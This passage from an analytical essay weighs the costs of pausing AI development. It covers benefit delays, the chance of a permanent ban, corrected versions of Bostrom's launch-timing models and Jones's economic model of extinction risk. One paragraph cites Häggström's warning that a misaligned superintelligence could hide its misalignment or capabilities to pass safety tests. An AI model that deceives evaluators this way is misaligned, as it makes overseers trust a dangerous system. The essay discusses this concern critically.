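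A slowdown that lets AI keep improving avoids some of this problem. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project published a plan in July 2026 to delay superintelligence to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, describes roughly a decade of slower and more transparent development in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox, partly to distribute AI's benefits. If people keep getting better models during that time, the benefits that don't require superintelligence could arrive much less than a decade late.

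### When investors leave

Companies can catch up after a pause only if they can still afford to invest. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress is driven by rising investment and Moore's law, the tendency of the number of transistors on a chip to double about every two years. Investment matters more in the short run, and it depends on momentum, the cost of borrowing and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum and probably lead to an AI winter, a long period in which funding and interest collapse, leaving progress to depend on Moore's law alone.

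The difference could be large. Suppose a company wants to train a model with 100 times today's computing power, and a dollar buys twice as much computing power every two years. If the company also doubles its spending every year, it reaches its goal in about 4.4 years. If its spending stays the same, it needs about 13.3 years. A one-year pause that permanently ended the growth in spending would therefore delay that model by almost nine years. (Better algorithms would reduce the computing power needed in both cases.)

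Wolajacy is right that a fall in investment could make the delay much longer than the pause, but "probably" seems too strong. Earlier AI winters came after AI failed to do what its promoters had promised. During a pause, companies could still sell existing models, and investors would know that stronger ones had been possible, but not when they could profit from them. A pause with a clear end, or clear conditions for ending, should therefore frighten investors less than an open-ended one.

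The years of benefit lost also depend on how a pause is designed. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a version in which one company stops training stronger models but resumes if others don't follow. The company keeps its income and expertise by moving staff to safety research and products, and the extra product work could help people get more out of existing models. Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who compares a pause to braking a car and pacing to not adding a giant rocket engine to it. Investors have much less reason to leave under pacing, because AI is still improving.

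### How a pause could become permanent

Bostrom describes two ways a brief pause could go on indefinitely. In one, people may postpone launching superintelligence each time the date comes, because an imminent danger seems much worse than a distant one. He compares this to a swimmer who has decided to swim but puts off getting into the cold water.

The other can happen even if everyone is consistent. Suppose the people in charge are mostly healthy and middle-aged, and would rather wait twenty years for safer AI. Twenty years later, they have died or retired. Their successors are also healthy and middle-aged, and prefer to wait another twenty years. Each generation makes a choice that suits it, but superintelligence never arrives. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this unless a single developer or an international body controlled the timing.

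The risk that a pause becomes a permanent ban depends on who imposes it. If the leading company pauses alone, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, perhaps within months. A government can sustain a moratorium longer, particularly if it is responding to a mass movement against AI rather than to its officials' technical judgement. Bostrom considers a permanent ban most likely under a tightly enforced global agreement, because development could not continue anywhere. A more limited agreement, in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check the data centres, would be less likely to become permanent.

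Stopping AI development may also be easier than restarting it. Carlsmith points out that a halt needs only a ban, while restarting requires somebody to judge when the next step is safe. An international body that made that judgment might need access to companies' algorithms and other secrets, which governments would be reluctant to share. Governments might therefore agree on the halt first and leave the conditions for ending it until later. A fixed expiry date would solve that problem, but development would then restart even if nobody had made it safe.

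*Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) describes plans for a global pause that would ideally last decades, while people study alignment or find ways to make humans more intelligent. Some versions would "fortify" the pause so that it could continue indefinitely. Someone who supports such a plan can't treat a very long delay as an unlikely accident, and should count most of that time as part of the expected loss.

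There is a little evidence that governments can end a restriction. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026. But this was a short restriction on one company's products, so we can infer little from it about how a global halt on development would end.

### Rules that slow the wrong things

Badly designed rules can delay benefits without delaying dangerous AI. If every hospital needs a year of paperwork before it may use an existing diagnostic model, patients wait a year longer while companies keep training stronger models on the same schedule. Bostrom calls such rules "safety theater" and adds that filling in forms can crowd out work that would make AI safer.

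This is one of 14 ways he thinks a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. In several others, the public waits for the benefits while the danger continues elsewhere. Developers might go underground or move to less cooperative countries. A national security exemption might shift work to the military, with less public oversight and more emphasis on weapons. Countries might sign a treaty and then cheat, or come into conflict over suspected cheating.

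Other failures would make a useful slowdown harder to achieve later. If a pause came too early, people might think it pointless and refuse another when they needed it. If people ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, those who gave them would lose credibility. Campaigning could draw attention to AI's strategic importance and intensify rivalry between countries. It could also radicalise some activists, or lead AI companies to unite defensively and cut off safety researchers.

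Bostrom also worries that a pause might cause a recession in which people fight over limited resources, or require an enforcement system that pushes governments towards totalitarianism. It would also leave the world exposed for longer to other dangers, including misuse of existing AI.

Bostrom calls these failures "many and quite plausible" but gives no probabilities, so the length of the list doesn't show that a slowdown would do more harm than good. Several could also happen without a slowdown. Countries already compete over AI, for example, and militaries could take an interest in it either way. Bostrom also notes that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause might lead to more funding for safety.

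### Would people really give AI up?

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) thinks the risk of stopping AI for an extremely long time is low, because people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares the worry to a burning man who won't let anyone put out the fire in case he can never get warm again. She also asks why people today should sacrifice a lot to prevent future people from making the decision, as if they would be less capable of making it.

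A country can give up a valuable technology for a generation. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, closed its last reactors in 1990, and still had none in operation three decades later. But France and many other countries kept their reactors, and the world never lost the knowledge of how to build them. A global ban on advanced AI would have to hold in every country that could build it, and it would become harder to enforce as chips and algorithms improved. A ban lasting a century therefore seems much less likely than one lasting ten or twenty years.

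Italy's example also shows that the decision to stop can follow an accident. An AI disaster caused by haste could lead to a ban longer than any slowdown governments are now considering. The attack by OpenAI's agents did far less damage than such a disaster would, yet it was one of Amodei's two reasons for proposing a slowdown. If AI agents had killed thousands of people, politicians would probably have wanted a much stronger response. Developing AI at full speed therefore also risks a long ban, and an estimate of the delay from a slowdown should subtract the expected delay from such a ban.

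### Putting a small chance of a long ban into numbers

Let $b$ be the benefit delay if the slowdown ends as planned, $q$ the probability that it turns into a ban, and $B$ the length of the ban in years. The expected delay is

$$E=(1-q)\,b+qB.$$

If a five-year slowdown delays benefits by the full five years and has a 2 percent chance of turning into a century-long ban, the expected delay is $0.98\times5+0.02\times100=6.9$ years. The chance of a ban adds about two years. A 5.3 percent chance would double the expected delay from five years to ten.

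The table compares this case with one where existing models, exemptions and catching up reduce the ordinary delay to three years.

| Chance of a century-long ban | Expected delay if benefits otherwise arrive 5 years late | Expected delay if benefits otherwise arrive 3 years late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 5.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 0.5% | 5.5 years | 3.5 years |
| 1% | 6.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 2% | 6.9 years | 4.9 years |
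| 5% | 9.8 years | 7.9 years |
| 10% | 14.5 years | 12.7 years |

A 2 percent chance of a ban thus cancels nearly all the benefit of shortening the delay from five years to three. If the chance is 10 percent, the planned length of the slowdown makes little difference.

These results depend on the ban lasting a century. If governments instead have a 5 percent chance of lifting it in each year after the planned five years, it lasts another 20 years on average, and a 2 percent chance of such a ban adds only 0.4 years to the expected delay. Grace's confidence in future people supports this assumption. But if Bostrom is right that each generation could have its own reasons for waiting, the yearly chance of lifting the ban might stay very low.

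Discounting also reduces the effect of a distant loss. If AI would provide the same benefit every year and the discount rate is 3 percent, the 2 percent chance of a century-long ban increases the expected loss by the equivalent of about half a year of benefits today, instead of about two years.

The risk of a ban after an accident can reduce the delay that a slowdown adds. If development at full speed has a 1 percent chance of causing an accident that leads to a century-long ban, it already has an expected delay of one year, so the slowdown adds 5.9 years instead of 6.9. If the chance is 3 percent, the slowdown adds only 3.9 years, less than its planned length.

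Nobody has measured the chance that a slowdown turns into a century-long ban, and a single figure for every kind of slowdown would be misleading. There is almost no chance of this when a company waits a few months, but the chance is much higher under a strictly enforced treaty with no procedure for restarting. For a five-year slowdown, lowering the chance from 2 to 1 percent reduces the expected delay by about a year, roughly as much as shortening the slowdown to four years.

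## Weighing the delay for people alive today

People alive today could die of ordinary causes while they wait for superintelligence, or in a catastrophe because they did not wait long enough. Bostrom analyzes this trade-off in detail and concludes that people should accept surprisingly high risks, and that the best delay is usually a few years at most. His formulas are correct, but the delays are short partly because he assumes a death rate more than three times the real one.

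### Surgery instead of Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity deciding whether to build superintelligence to a patient with severe heart disease. He prefers this to some critics' comparison with Russian roulette, which suggests that people would be safe if they left the gun alone. Without an operation, the patient can expect to live for several more months, with a small but growing risk of dying each day. Bypass surgery might kill him immediately or give him many more years in better health. It may make sense to wait for a more skilful surgeon, but not for too long.

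The simplest version of the argument leaves out waiting. People launch superintelligence now, meaning that they put it into wide use, or they never do. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left, a figure that Bostrom gets by subtracting the world's median age from life expectancy at birth. If the launch goes well, everyone keeps the mortality hazard of a healthy 20-year-old and lives for another 1,400 years on average. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability $x$ of catastrophe, launching raises life expectancy if

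$$(1-x)\times 1400>40,\qquad\text{so}\qquad x<1-\frac{40}{1400}\approx 97\%.$$

The limit is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40, so any chance of success above one in 35 is enough.

The general formula also allows for changes in the quality of life. Let $m_0$ be the mortality hazard before the launch and $m_1$ the hazard after a successful one. If a hazard $m$ never changes, life expectancy is $1/m$. Let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching is then better than never launching if

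$$x<1-\frac{q_0m_1}{q_1m_0}.$$

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

In the bottom row, AI adds only 20 years to people's lives, perhaps because it cures many diseases but not ageing. People should then accept a risk of up to 33 percent. The most extreme results therefore depend on a cure for ageing and on everyone receiving it. If 1 percent of people got the 1,400 years and everyone else still had 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the highest acceptable risk would be about 25 percent.

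Bostrom also published the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, where he told one reader that this model shows only that taking a 97 percent risk would raise life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. In any case, people have a third option, waiting until the launch is safer.

### When to stop waiting

Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at $p_0$ and falls as safety research advances, so that a launch after $t$ years has a risk of $P(t)=p_0e^{-rt}$. A person's expected remaining life is then

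$$E(t)=\frac{1-e^{-m_0t}}{m_0}+e^{-m_0t}\,\bigl(1-P(t)\bigr)\,\frac{1}{m_1}.$$

The first term is the time that people can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until then, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the long life that follows. Differentiating gives

$$E'(t)=\frac{e^{-m_0t}}{m_1}\Bigl[rP-\bigl(m_0(1-P)-m_1\bigr)\Bigr],$$

so another moment of waiting is worthwhile as long as

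$$rP>m_0(1-P)-m_1.$$

The left side is the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe. The right side is the yearly chance of dying before the launch, multiplied by $1-P$ because an early death forfeits the long life only if the launch would have succeeded. The small credit $m_1$ accounts for the year people live while waiting, which is worth 1/1400 of the long life.

Bostrom uses $m_0=1/40$ and $m_1=1/1400$. If the risk falls by 10 percent a year, $r=-\ln 0.9\approx 0.105$. From a starting risk of 50 percent, the first year of waiting lowers the risk at a rate of 5.3 percentage points a year and costs only 1.2 points, so people should wait. The two sides become equal at a risk of

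$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}\approx 18.6\%,$$

and getting there takes

$$t^*=\frac{1}{r}\ln\frac{p_0}{P^*}.$$

The wait is 9.4 years from a risk of 50 percent and 8.1 months from 20 percent, the same as in the paper. The shorter figure is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions because 20 percent is so close to the stopping point. If "10 percent a year" means a continuous rate of exactly $r=0.10$, the wait from 20 percent drops to about 3.5 months, while the wait from 50 percent is still about 9.4 years.

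The next table gives more of Bostrom's results, with one correction. For a starting risk of 95 percent and progress of 1 percent, the published wait is 14.3 years, but a LessWrong reader who rebuilt the model found that this is a misprint for 31.4.

| Yearly fall in risk | From 5% | From 20% | From 50% | From 80% | From 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
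| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years | 31.4 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

A short wait is better if safety research is either very fast or very slow. Fast research soon removes most of the risk, while very slow research reduces it too little to make up for the people who die during the wait. For example, if the risk is 50 percent and research removes 1 percent of it each year, a year of waiting lowers the risk by half a percentage point, but the loss from the delay is more than twice as large.

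Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already derived a similar rule for humanity as a whole. Under his rule, humanity should launch AGI when the yearly proportional gain in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly chance that something else causes human extinction. Bostrom's rule replaces most of that background risk with an individual's yearly chance of dying, which is much higher, so it leads to much shorter waits.

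The 1,400 years that success would give people matter less here than in the choice between now and never. Even an infinitely long life would raise the stopping point only from 18.6 to 19.2 percent, because a longer life makes it more important both to survive until the launch and to survive the launch itself. A much smaller gain would change the answer. If success gave people only 60 years, they should wait nearly 11 years if the risk starts at 20 percent and nearly 20 years if it starts at 50 percent.

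### Discounting, better lives and caution

So far the model has not discounted later years. At the 3 percent discount rate that Bostrom uses next, the 1,400 years count as about 33 years today, and the 40 years count as 18. This makes launching much less attractive, so people should wait longer.

If life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, it is worth 65 of today's years instead of 33, and people should wait less. But with 3 percent discounting and 10 percent safety progress, even an infinitely good life would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below about 34 percent. Above that, people would gain more from the added safety of waiting than they would lose to death and discounting.

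The last adjustment is for diminishing marginal utility. Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, although it leaves their life expectancy unchanged. Bostrom takes a utility function from health economics,

$$u(x)=\frac{x^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma},\qquad \gamma=0.26,$$

where $x$ is the discounted, quality-adjusted length of a life. Doubling $x$ then multiplies its value by about 1.67 instead of 2, so a person with these preferences would refuse the coin flip.

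The table adds these assumptions one at a time, with the risk falling by 10 percent a year. The second column shows the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch.

| Assumptions | Limit for now or never | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life expectancy alone | 97% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With 3% discounting | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
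| And life twice as good | 72% | No wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And diminishing utility | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting alone cuts the 97 percent figure to 44 percent, because the higher figure assumes that the year 3300 matters as much as next year. Discounting has less effect on the wait before launch, and a higher rate can even shorten it. If life after the launch is twice as good and the initial risk is 50 percent, raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent shortens the wait from 6.7 to 5.7 years, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

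The launch is still dangerous after these waits. With all three adjustments, people who start from a 50 percent risk that everyone dies wait more than eight years and launch when that risk has fallen to 20.6 percent.

### Fast to the capability, then a pause

Nobody can launch superintelligence yet, and safety research probably won't advance at a constant rate. Bostrom therefore divides the wait into the time until developers have a system they could launch and any pause before they launch it. Until that system exists, researchers have to study weaker ones and guess what it will be like. During the pause, they can examine the system itself, run it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their research.

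He expects this to lead to rapid progress that soon slows. In his scenarios, the risk falls at 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years of the pause, at 25 percent for the next year, at 5 or 10 percent for five more years, and at 2 percent after that. If the system exists today and the risk falls at 5 percent a year during the five-year stage, the best pause lasts 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5 percent, 1.3 years for 20 or 50 percent, and 6.3 years for 80 percent.

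These numbers come almost directly from the assumed stages. The first stage ends after 0.3 years (3.6 months), the second after 1.3 years and the third after 6.3 years. In many of the scenarios, the pause ends when safety research slows down, so a longer burst of fast safety research would mean a longer pause. Nobody knows whether such a burst would happen or how long it would last.

Bostrom also considers what happens if people can speed up the system's development. In one example, the system is five years away, and safety research before then reduces the risk by only 5 percent a year. If the initial risk is 20 or 50 percent, it is best to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned. He prefers to spend the available time after the system is built ("swift to harbor, slow to berth") because the years before then are the least productive for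 safety.

In the same example, hurrying can be a mistake if developers launch the system as soon as they have it, without pausing first. With discounting and a doubled quality of life, but without diminishing utility, launching becomes worthwhile once the risk falls to about 37 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent, it will still be nearly 39 percent after five years, so the full five-year delay is better. If it starts at 20 percent, hurrying is best whether or not developers pause before launching. A company that leads by only a few months probably couldn't pause for 1.3 years without its competitors' cooperation.

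In the final model, developers can learn how dangerous the system is by testing it. They start by treating seven risk levels between 1 and 99 percent as equally likely, and run a test each time safety research cuts the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the system's risk, so a system with a 20 percent risk passes 80 percent of the time, and one with an 80 percent risk passes 20 percent of the time. If those two levels were equally likely before a test, a pass makes the lower one four times as likely as the higher one.

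Testing lets developers launch safe systems early and hold dangerous ones back. If the system exists today and the five-year stage runs at 5 percent, a system with a 1 percent initial risk launches after 1.4 years on average, and one with a 99 percent risk after 8.9 years. Testing raises the average wait from 3.9 years under the best fixed pause to about 5 years, and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. When the five-year stage runs at 10 percent, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and slightly raises the risk. Across the eight scenarios, Bostrom finds that testing increases expected utility by between 0.06 and 3.6 percent. He attributes these small gains partly to his assumption that tests are rare and rather insensitive.

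But the model also assumes that a dangerous system cannot cheat on tests. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment or its intelligence. If the most dangerous systems are also the best at passing tests, a pass could raise developers' confidence when it should lower it.

### Real death rates

A constant mortality hazard of 1/40 means that about 2.5 percent of people die each year, which would be more than 200 million deaths in a world of 8.3 billion. The 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites in his introduction amount to about 0.75 percent a year.

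The two figures conflict because the risk of dying rises with age. Most people are fairly young and very unlikely to die next year, but they still have only a few decades left. Assuming a constant annual risk of 1/40 gives the right average remaining life but puts deaths much too early, so 22 percent of people die within ten years, compared with about 8 percent in reality. This error matters a great deal for timing, because the harm from waiting another year depends on how many people die in that year. It doesn't affect the choice between now and never, which depends only on total life expectancy.

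If $m_0$ is 0.0075 and nothing else changes, a year of waiting at a risk of 20 percent still improves safety by about 2.1 percentage points, but the loss from waiting falls from 1.9 points to 0.5. Under the waiting rule, the stopping point falls from a risk of 18.6 percent to 6.0 percent.

| Risk falls by 10% a year | Hazard of 1/40 | Hazard of 0.75% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From 20%, life expectancy alone | 8.1 months | 11.4 years |
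| From 50%, life expectancy alone | 9.4 years | 20.1 years |
| From 20%, with 3% discounting and life twice as good | No wait | 2.4 years |
| From 50%, with 3% discounting and life twice as good | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |

A constant death rate of 0.75 percent overcorrects a little, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. If their death rate instead starts at 0.75 percent and grows by 2 percent a year, it reaches about 1.1 percent after 20 years. The same rule applies, with each year's death rate in place of $m_0$. Judged by life expectancy alone, people should then wait about 10 years if the risk starts at 20 percent and 17 years if it starts at 50 percent.

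None of the paper's seven appendices uses the actual death rate. For the pause after developers have the system, Bostrom does try doubling the hazard from 1/40 to 1/20, in case early AI makes the world more dangerous, and lowering it to 1/1400. The actual rate lies between 1/40 and 1/1400. The middle column below shows the results of using it in the staged model, with its discounting and diminishing utility. The table assumes that the system exists today.

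| Initial risk | Best pause at 1/40 | Best pause at 0.75% | Best pause at 1/1400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | About 9 years | 18.0 years |

At a starting risk of 20 percent, the pause should still be brief, because the assumed burst of safety research has already removed nearly half of the risk. At 50 percent, it should last more than six years. In the example where the system is five years away, people who start from a 50 percent risk should still build it early but launch it about two years later than planned, instead of 3.7 years earlier.

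Accelerationists can fairly reply that waiting has dangers beyond ordinary deaths. Bostrom points out that a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or a breakdown of order could also kill many people before superintelligence arrives. If there is also a 1 percent yearly chance of a disaster that would kill everyone, and a successful launch would prevent it, the wait judged by life expectancy alone gets shorter. It falls from 11.4 to 3.6 years for a starting risk of 20 percent, and from 20.1 to 12.3 years for a starting risk of 50 percent. Justifying Bostrom's short waits this way requires a background risk higher than the real death rate.

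Another worry, raised by a LessWrong reader, is that the wait would never end, because people who should wait three years today might find next year that they should wait three more. That doesn't happen in these models, because the risk falls in the meantime and the remaining wait gets shorter. With real death rates, though, repeating the calculation does lengthen the wait somewhat. Starting from a 50 percent risk, the wait is about 17 years if only the people alive today are counted. It is closer to 20 if people repeat the calculation every year for everyone then alive, because the children born in the meantime keep the average death rate down.

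### Is this the right thing to maximise?

Many of Bostrom's readers on LessWrong objected more to the paper's moral basis than to its arithmetic. Jan Kulveit objected that it combines a person-affecting view with a very thin idea of what is good for people. Ordinary people want their children to have happy lives, the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they understand, and counting QALYs captures little of this. Kulveit also argued that the surgery analogy leaves out the patient's own wishes, as if a social planner decided when to operate.

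Bostrom answered that the patient presumably makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the odds to help him choose. He agreed that people care about their children, which favours a longer wait, but said they also care about their parents, which favours a shorter one. In the paper, he argues that such concerns might roughly cancel out. He also finds that giving priority to people who are old, sick or poor would shorten the wait. These replies address love for particular people alive now, but not the wish that humanity should continue, which Bostrom said belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

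Oliver Habryka argued that the person-affecting view gives absurd advice when applied to the past. Suppose an alchemist in 1500 had a potion with a 5 percent chance of giving everyone a 1,400-year life and a 95 percent chance of killing everyone. Under the formula for a now-or-never choice, people in 1500 should have drunk it. If they had, almost certainly nobody would be alive today. The person-affecting view doesn't count this as a loss to us, because we would never have existed.

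Bostrom replied that he does not hold the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one of several moral views that each get some weight in a "moral parliament", and thinks it useful to study one view at a time. He also argued that governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they weigh all possible future generations equally. That is probably true, but it doesn't rebut the alchemist example, because governments can care much less about future people than about present ones and still care far too much to risk extinction for a 5 percent chance of longer lives.

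Even a little concern for future generations justifies a much longer wait. The reader who found the misprint asked what would happen if people gave up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of those generations. If the risk of extinction starts at 20 percent and progress reduces it by 10 percent a year, people maximize their own life expectancy, at 1,120 years, by waiting 8 months. If they wait 11 years, they still expect 1,008 years, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6 to about 6 percent. Ten extra years of waiting therefore reduce the life expectancy of people alive today fairly little, even with the exaggerated death rate, and make humanity's survival much more likely.

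The same reader pointed to a footnote that lets the probability of catastrophe also stand for the expected share of people who die. A launch that was certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life would then score the same as one with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. The reader argued that most people would find the first launch monstrous, but that the second is worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that the simple model leaves out fairness between people, and that killing a random group may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. The second reply seems weak, because launching a system that kills everyone is more than allowing something to happen.

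A user called cousin_it objected that catastrophe can be worse than death, because the powerful might align AI with themselves and keep everyone else in servitude forever. Others doubted this, since nobody would have an economic reason to enslave people once machines did all work better. cousin_it replied that the wish to dominate is not economic. Bostrom's models give a failed launch a value of zero. If it were instead as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the highest risk of failure at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97 to 49 percent.

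Häggström shares several of these objections and adds that Bostrom does not mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence. He also doubts that people have the preferences the model assumes. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would find the question crazy rather than answer 95, 20 or even 1 percent. He is guessing, and people might answer differently if they were seriously ill. But if Häggström is right, a launch based on the model would override most people's wishes on the grounds that it was good for them.

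Häggström is also angry about how the paper presents its conclusions. Bostrom limits them to existing people and declines to recommend any policy. Häggström calls this a "deniability clause", because readers will take away a case for speed that Bostrom can then disown. Kulveit made a similar prediction, and some evidence supports them. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, wrote in the heading of his summary that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it", although he added that a pause near the end might make sense. The paper's wording also invites this reading. Bostrom states without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. In one version he calls it "clear" that developing superintelligence reasonably soon would raise our life expectancy, but in the LessWrong version he calls it only "plausible".

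### Long lives by other means

One reader complained that Bostrom models safety research in eight scenarios but never estimates the chance that people could live much longer without superintelligence, though Bostrom agrees this could considerably delay the best launch date. His tables include only the case where mortality has already fallen sharply. In that case, if the system is already built and the initial risk is 50 percent, the best pause is 6.3 years at a 3 percent discount rate and 14.9 years at 1.5 percent.

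Another reader, quetzal_rainbow, proposed cryonics, preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. The argument for superintelligence works at least as well for cryonics, because a small chance of a very long life is worth a lot to someone who would otherwise die, and a failure kills nobody else. Cryonics would also make waiting less harmful. If future doctors could revive half of the people who died before the launch, a year's delay would permanently end about half as many lives.

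Bostrom accepts that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that today's preservation methods already work, but hardly anyone uses them, and he considers the social obstacles formidable. More people would want anti-ageing drugs, though these might be expensive, and research has been slow. He adds that AI short of superintelligence might speed up this research, which he sees as another reason to pause as late as possible.

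His answer is convincing for a wait of a year or two, when new drugs could hardly change how many people die. It is less convincing for the waits of 10 to 20 years that follow from real death rates, because ordinary medicine and weaker AI systems might well reduce deaths over that time. Each reduction would make it worthwhile to wait somewhat longer.

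## Weighing higher income against the risk of extinction

Bostrom's models count years of life, and count income only as far as it makes those years better. Economists usually start from income. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, one of the first economics papers on this trade-off, Jones asks how large a risk of extinction people should accept for faster growth. Under the assumptions he finds most plausible, they should accept a risk of only a few percent, unless AI also helps them live much longer.

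### How long to run a dangerous AI

Suppose people can switch on an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate $g$, but each year of running it has a probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. After $T$ years, consumption has risen from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and the chance that humanity has survived is $e^{-\delta T}$. People then switch the AI off and keep the higher consumption forever. If $u(c)$ is the well-being that a year of consumption $c$ provides, they should choose $T$ to maximise

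$$e^{-\delta T}\,u\left(c_0e^{gT}\right).$$

Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as the gain from growth, $g\,u'(c)\,c$, exceeds the expected loss of life, $\delta\,u(c)$. People should therefore stop when

$$v(c)=\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c}=\frac{g}{\delta}.$$

Here $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. If $g$ is 10 percent and $\delta$ is 1 percent, another year of AI raises consumption in every later year by 10 percent and reduces the expected number of later years of life by 1 percent. That is a good trade if a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption.

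Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States today is worth about six times average annual consumption. The usual value of a statistical life is around $10 million, which works out to about $250,000 per year for a 40-year-old with 40 years left. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year.

The value of a year of life relative to consumption is now 6, which is below the threshold of 10, so people should switch the AI on. This ratio rises as they get richer, and they should switch the AI off once it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra money loses its benefit. Economists also call $\gamma$ risk aversion, because people who gain little from extra money have little reason to gamble for it.

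| $\gamma$ | Years of AI | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, $v$ rises by one each time consumption grows by a factor of about 2.7. For $v$ to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of $e^4\approx 55$, which takes 40 years at 10 percent growth. (US income per person has grown about 18-fold since 1870.) With $\gamma=2$, the formula becomes $v=7c-1$, where today's consumption is 1. Then $v$ reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher, which takes 4.5 years at the same growth rate.

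If $\delta$ is 2 percent instead of 1, $g/\delta$ is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should never switch the AI on, whatever $\gamma$ is. Jones admits that both values of $\delta$ are "completely made up". So whether to run the AI for 40 years or never switch it on depends on a difference in risk that nobody can measure.

The starting value also matters. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a newer figure of $56,000 for average consumption, which would make a year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. With $\delta$ at 2 percent, people should then run the AI for about five years under logarithmic utility, or one year if $\gamma=2$. Someone who consumes half as much as the average American should also be more willing to accept the risk. With $\gamma=2$ and a starting value of 6 for the average American, the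 poorer person should want about five years of AI even at the higher risk.

### Why infinite income adds so little

When $\gamma=2$, well-being in Jones's model is $u(c)=7-1/c$. At today's consumption ($c=1$) it is 6. If people became ten times as rich it would be 6.9, and with infinite consumption it would be 7, so infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth. If incomes would otherwise stay where they are, people should accept at most a 1-in-7 chance of extinction in exchange for infinite wealth, because a 6-in-7 chance of 7 is worth the same as the 6 they already have.

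Incomes also grow without AI, and Jones's second model allows for this. Using AI now carries a one-time risk of killing everyone, and if people survive, growth rises from 2 percent a year to 10 percent or consumption becomes infinite at once. If $U_0$ is total well-being without AI and $U_{AI}$ is total well-being with AI that turns out safe, the highest acceptable risk is

$$\delta^*=1-\frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}.$$

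With $\gamma=2$, the limit is 4.9 percent for 10 percent growth and 7.1 percent for infinite consumption. The 7.1 percent limit is half of 1 in 7 because ordinary growth would bring half of the possible gain anyway, after discounting.

Logarithmic utility has no upper bound, so infinite consumption would be worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and prefers a $\gamma$ above 1, as many economists do. If he is right, the large differences between forecasts of AI-driven growth matter much less for weighing income against extinction risk than they do for GDP, because most of the benefit comes from the first few doublings of income, which people in rich countries have already had.

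### AI that also lengthens life

The limits are much higher if AI reduces deaths. Jones assumes that people have a 1 percent chance of dying each year, fairly close to the actual 0.75 percent, and that AI halves it. Life expectancy in the model then doubles from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the highest risk of extinction that people should accept.

| $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
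| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

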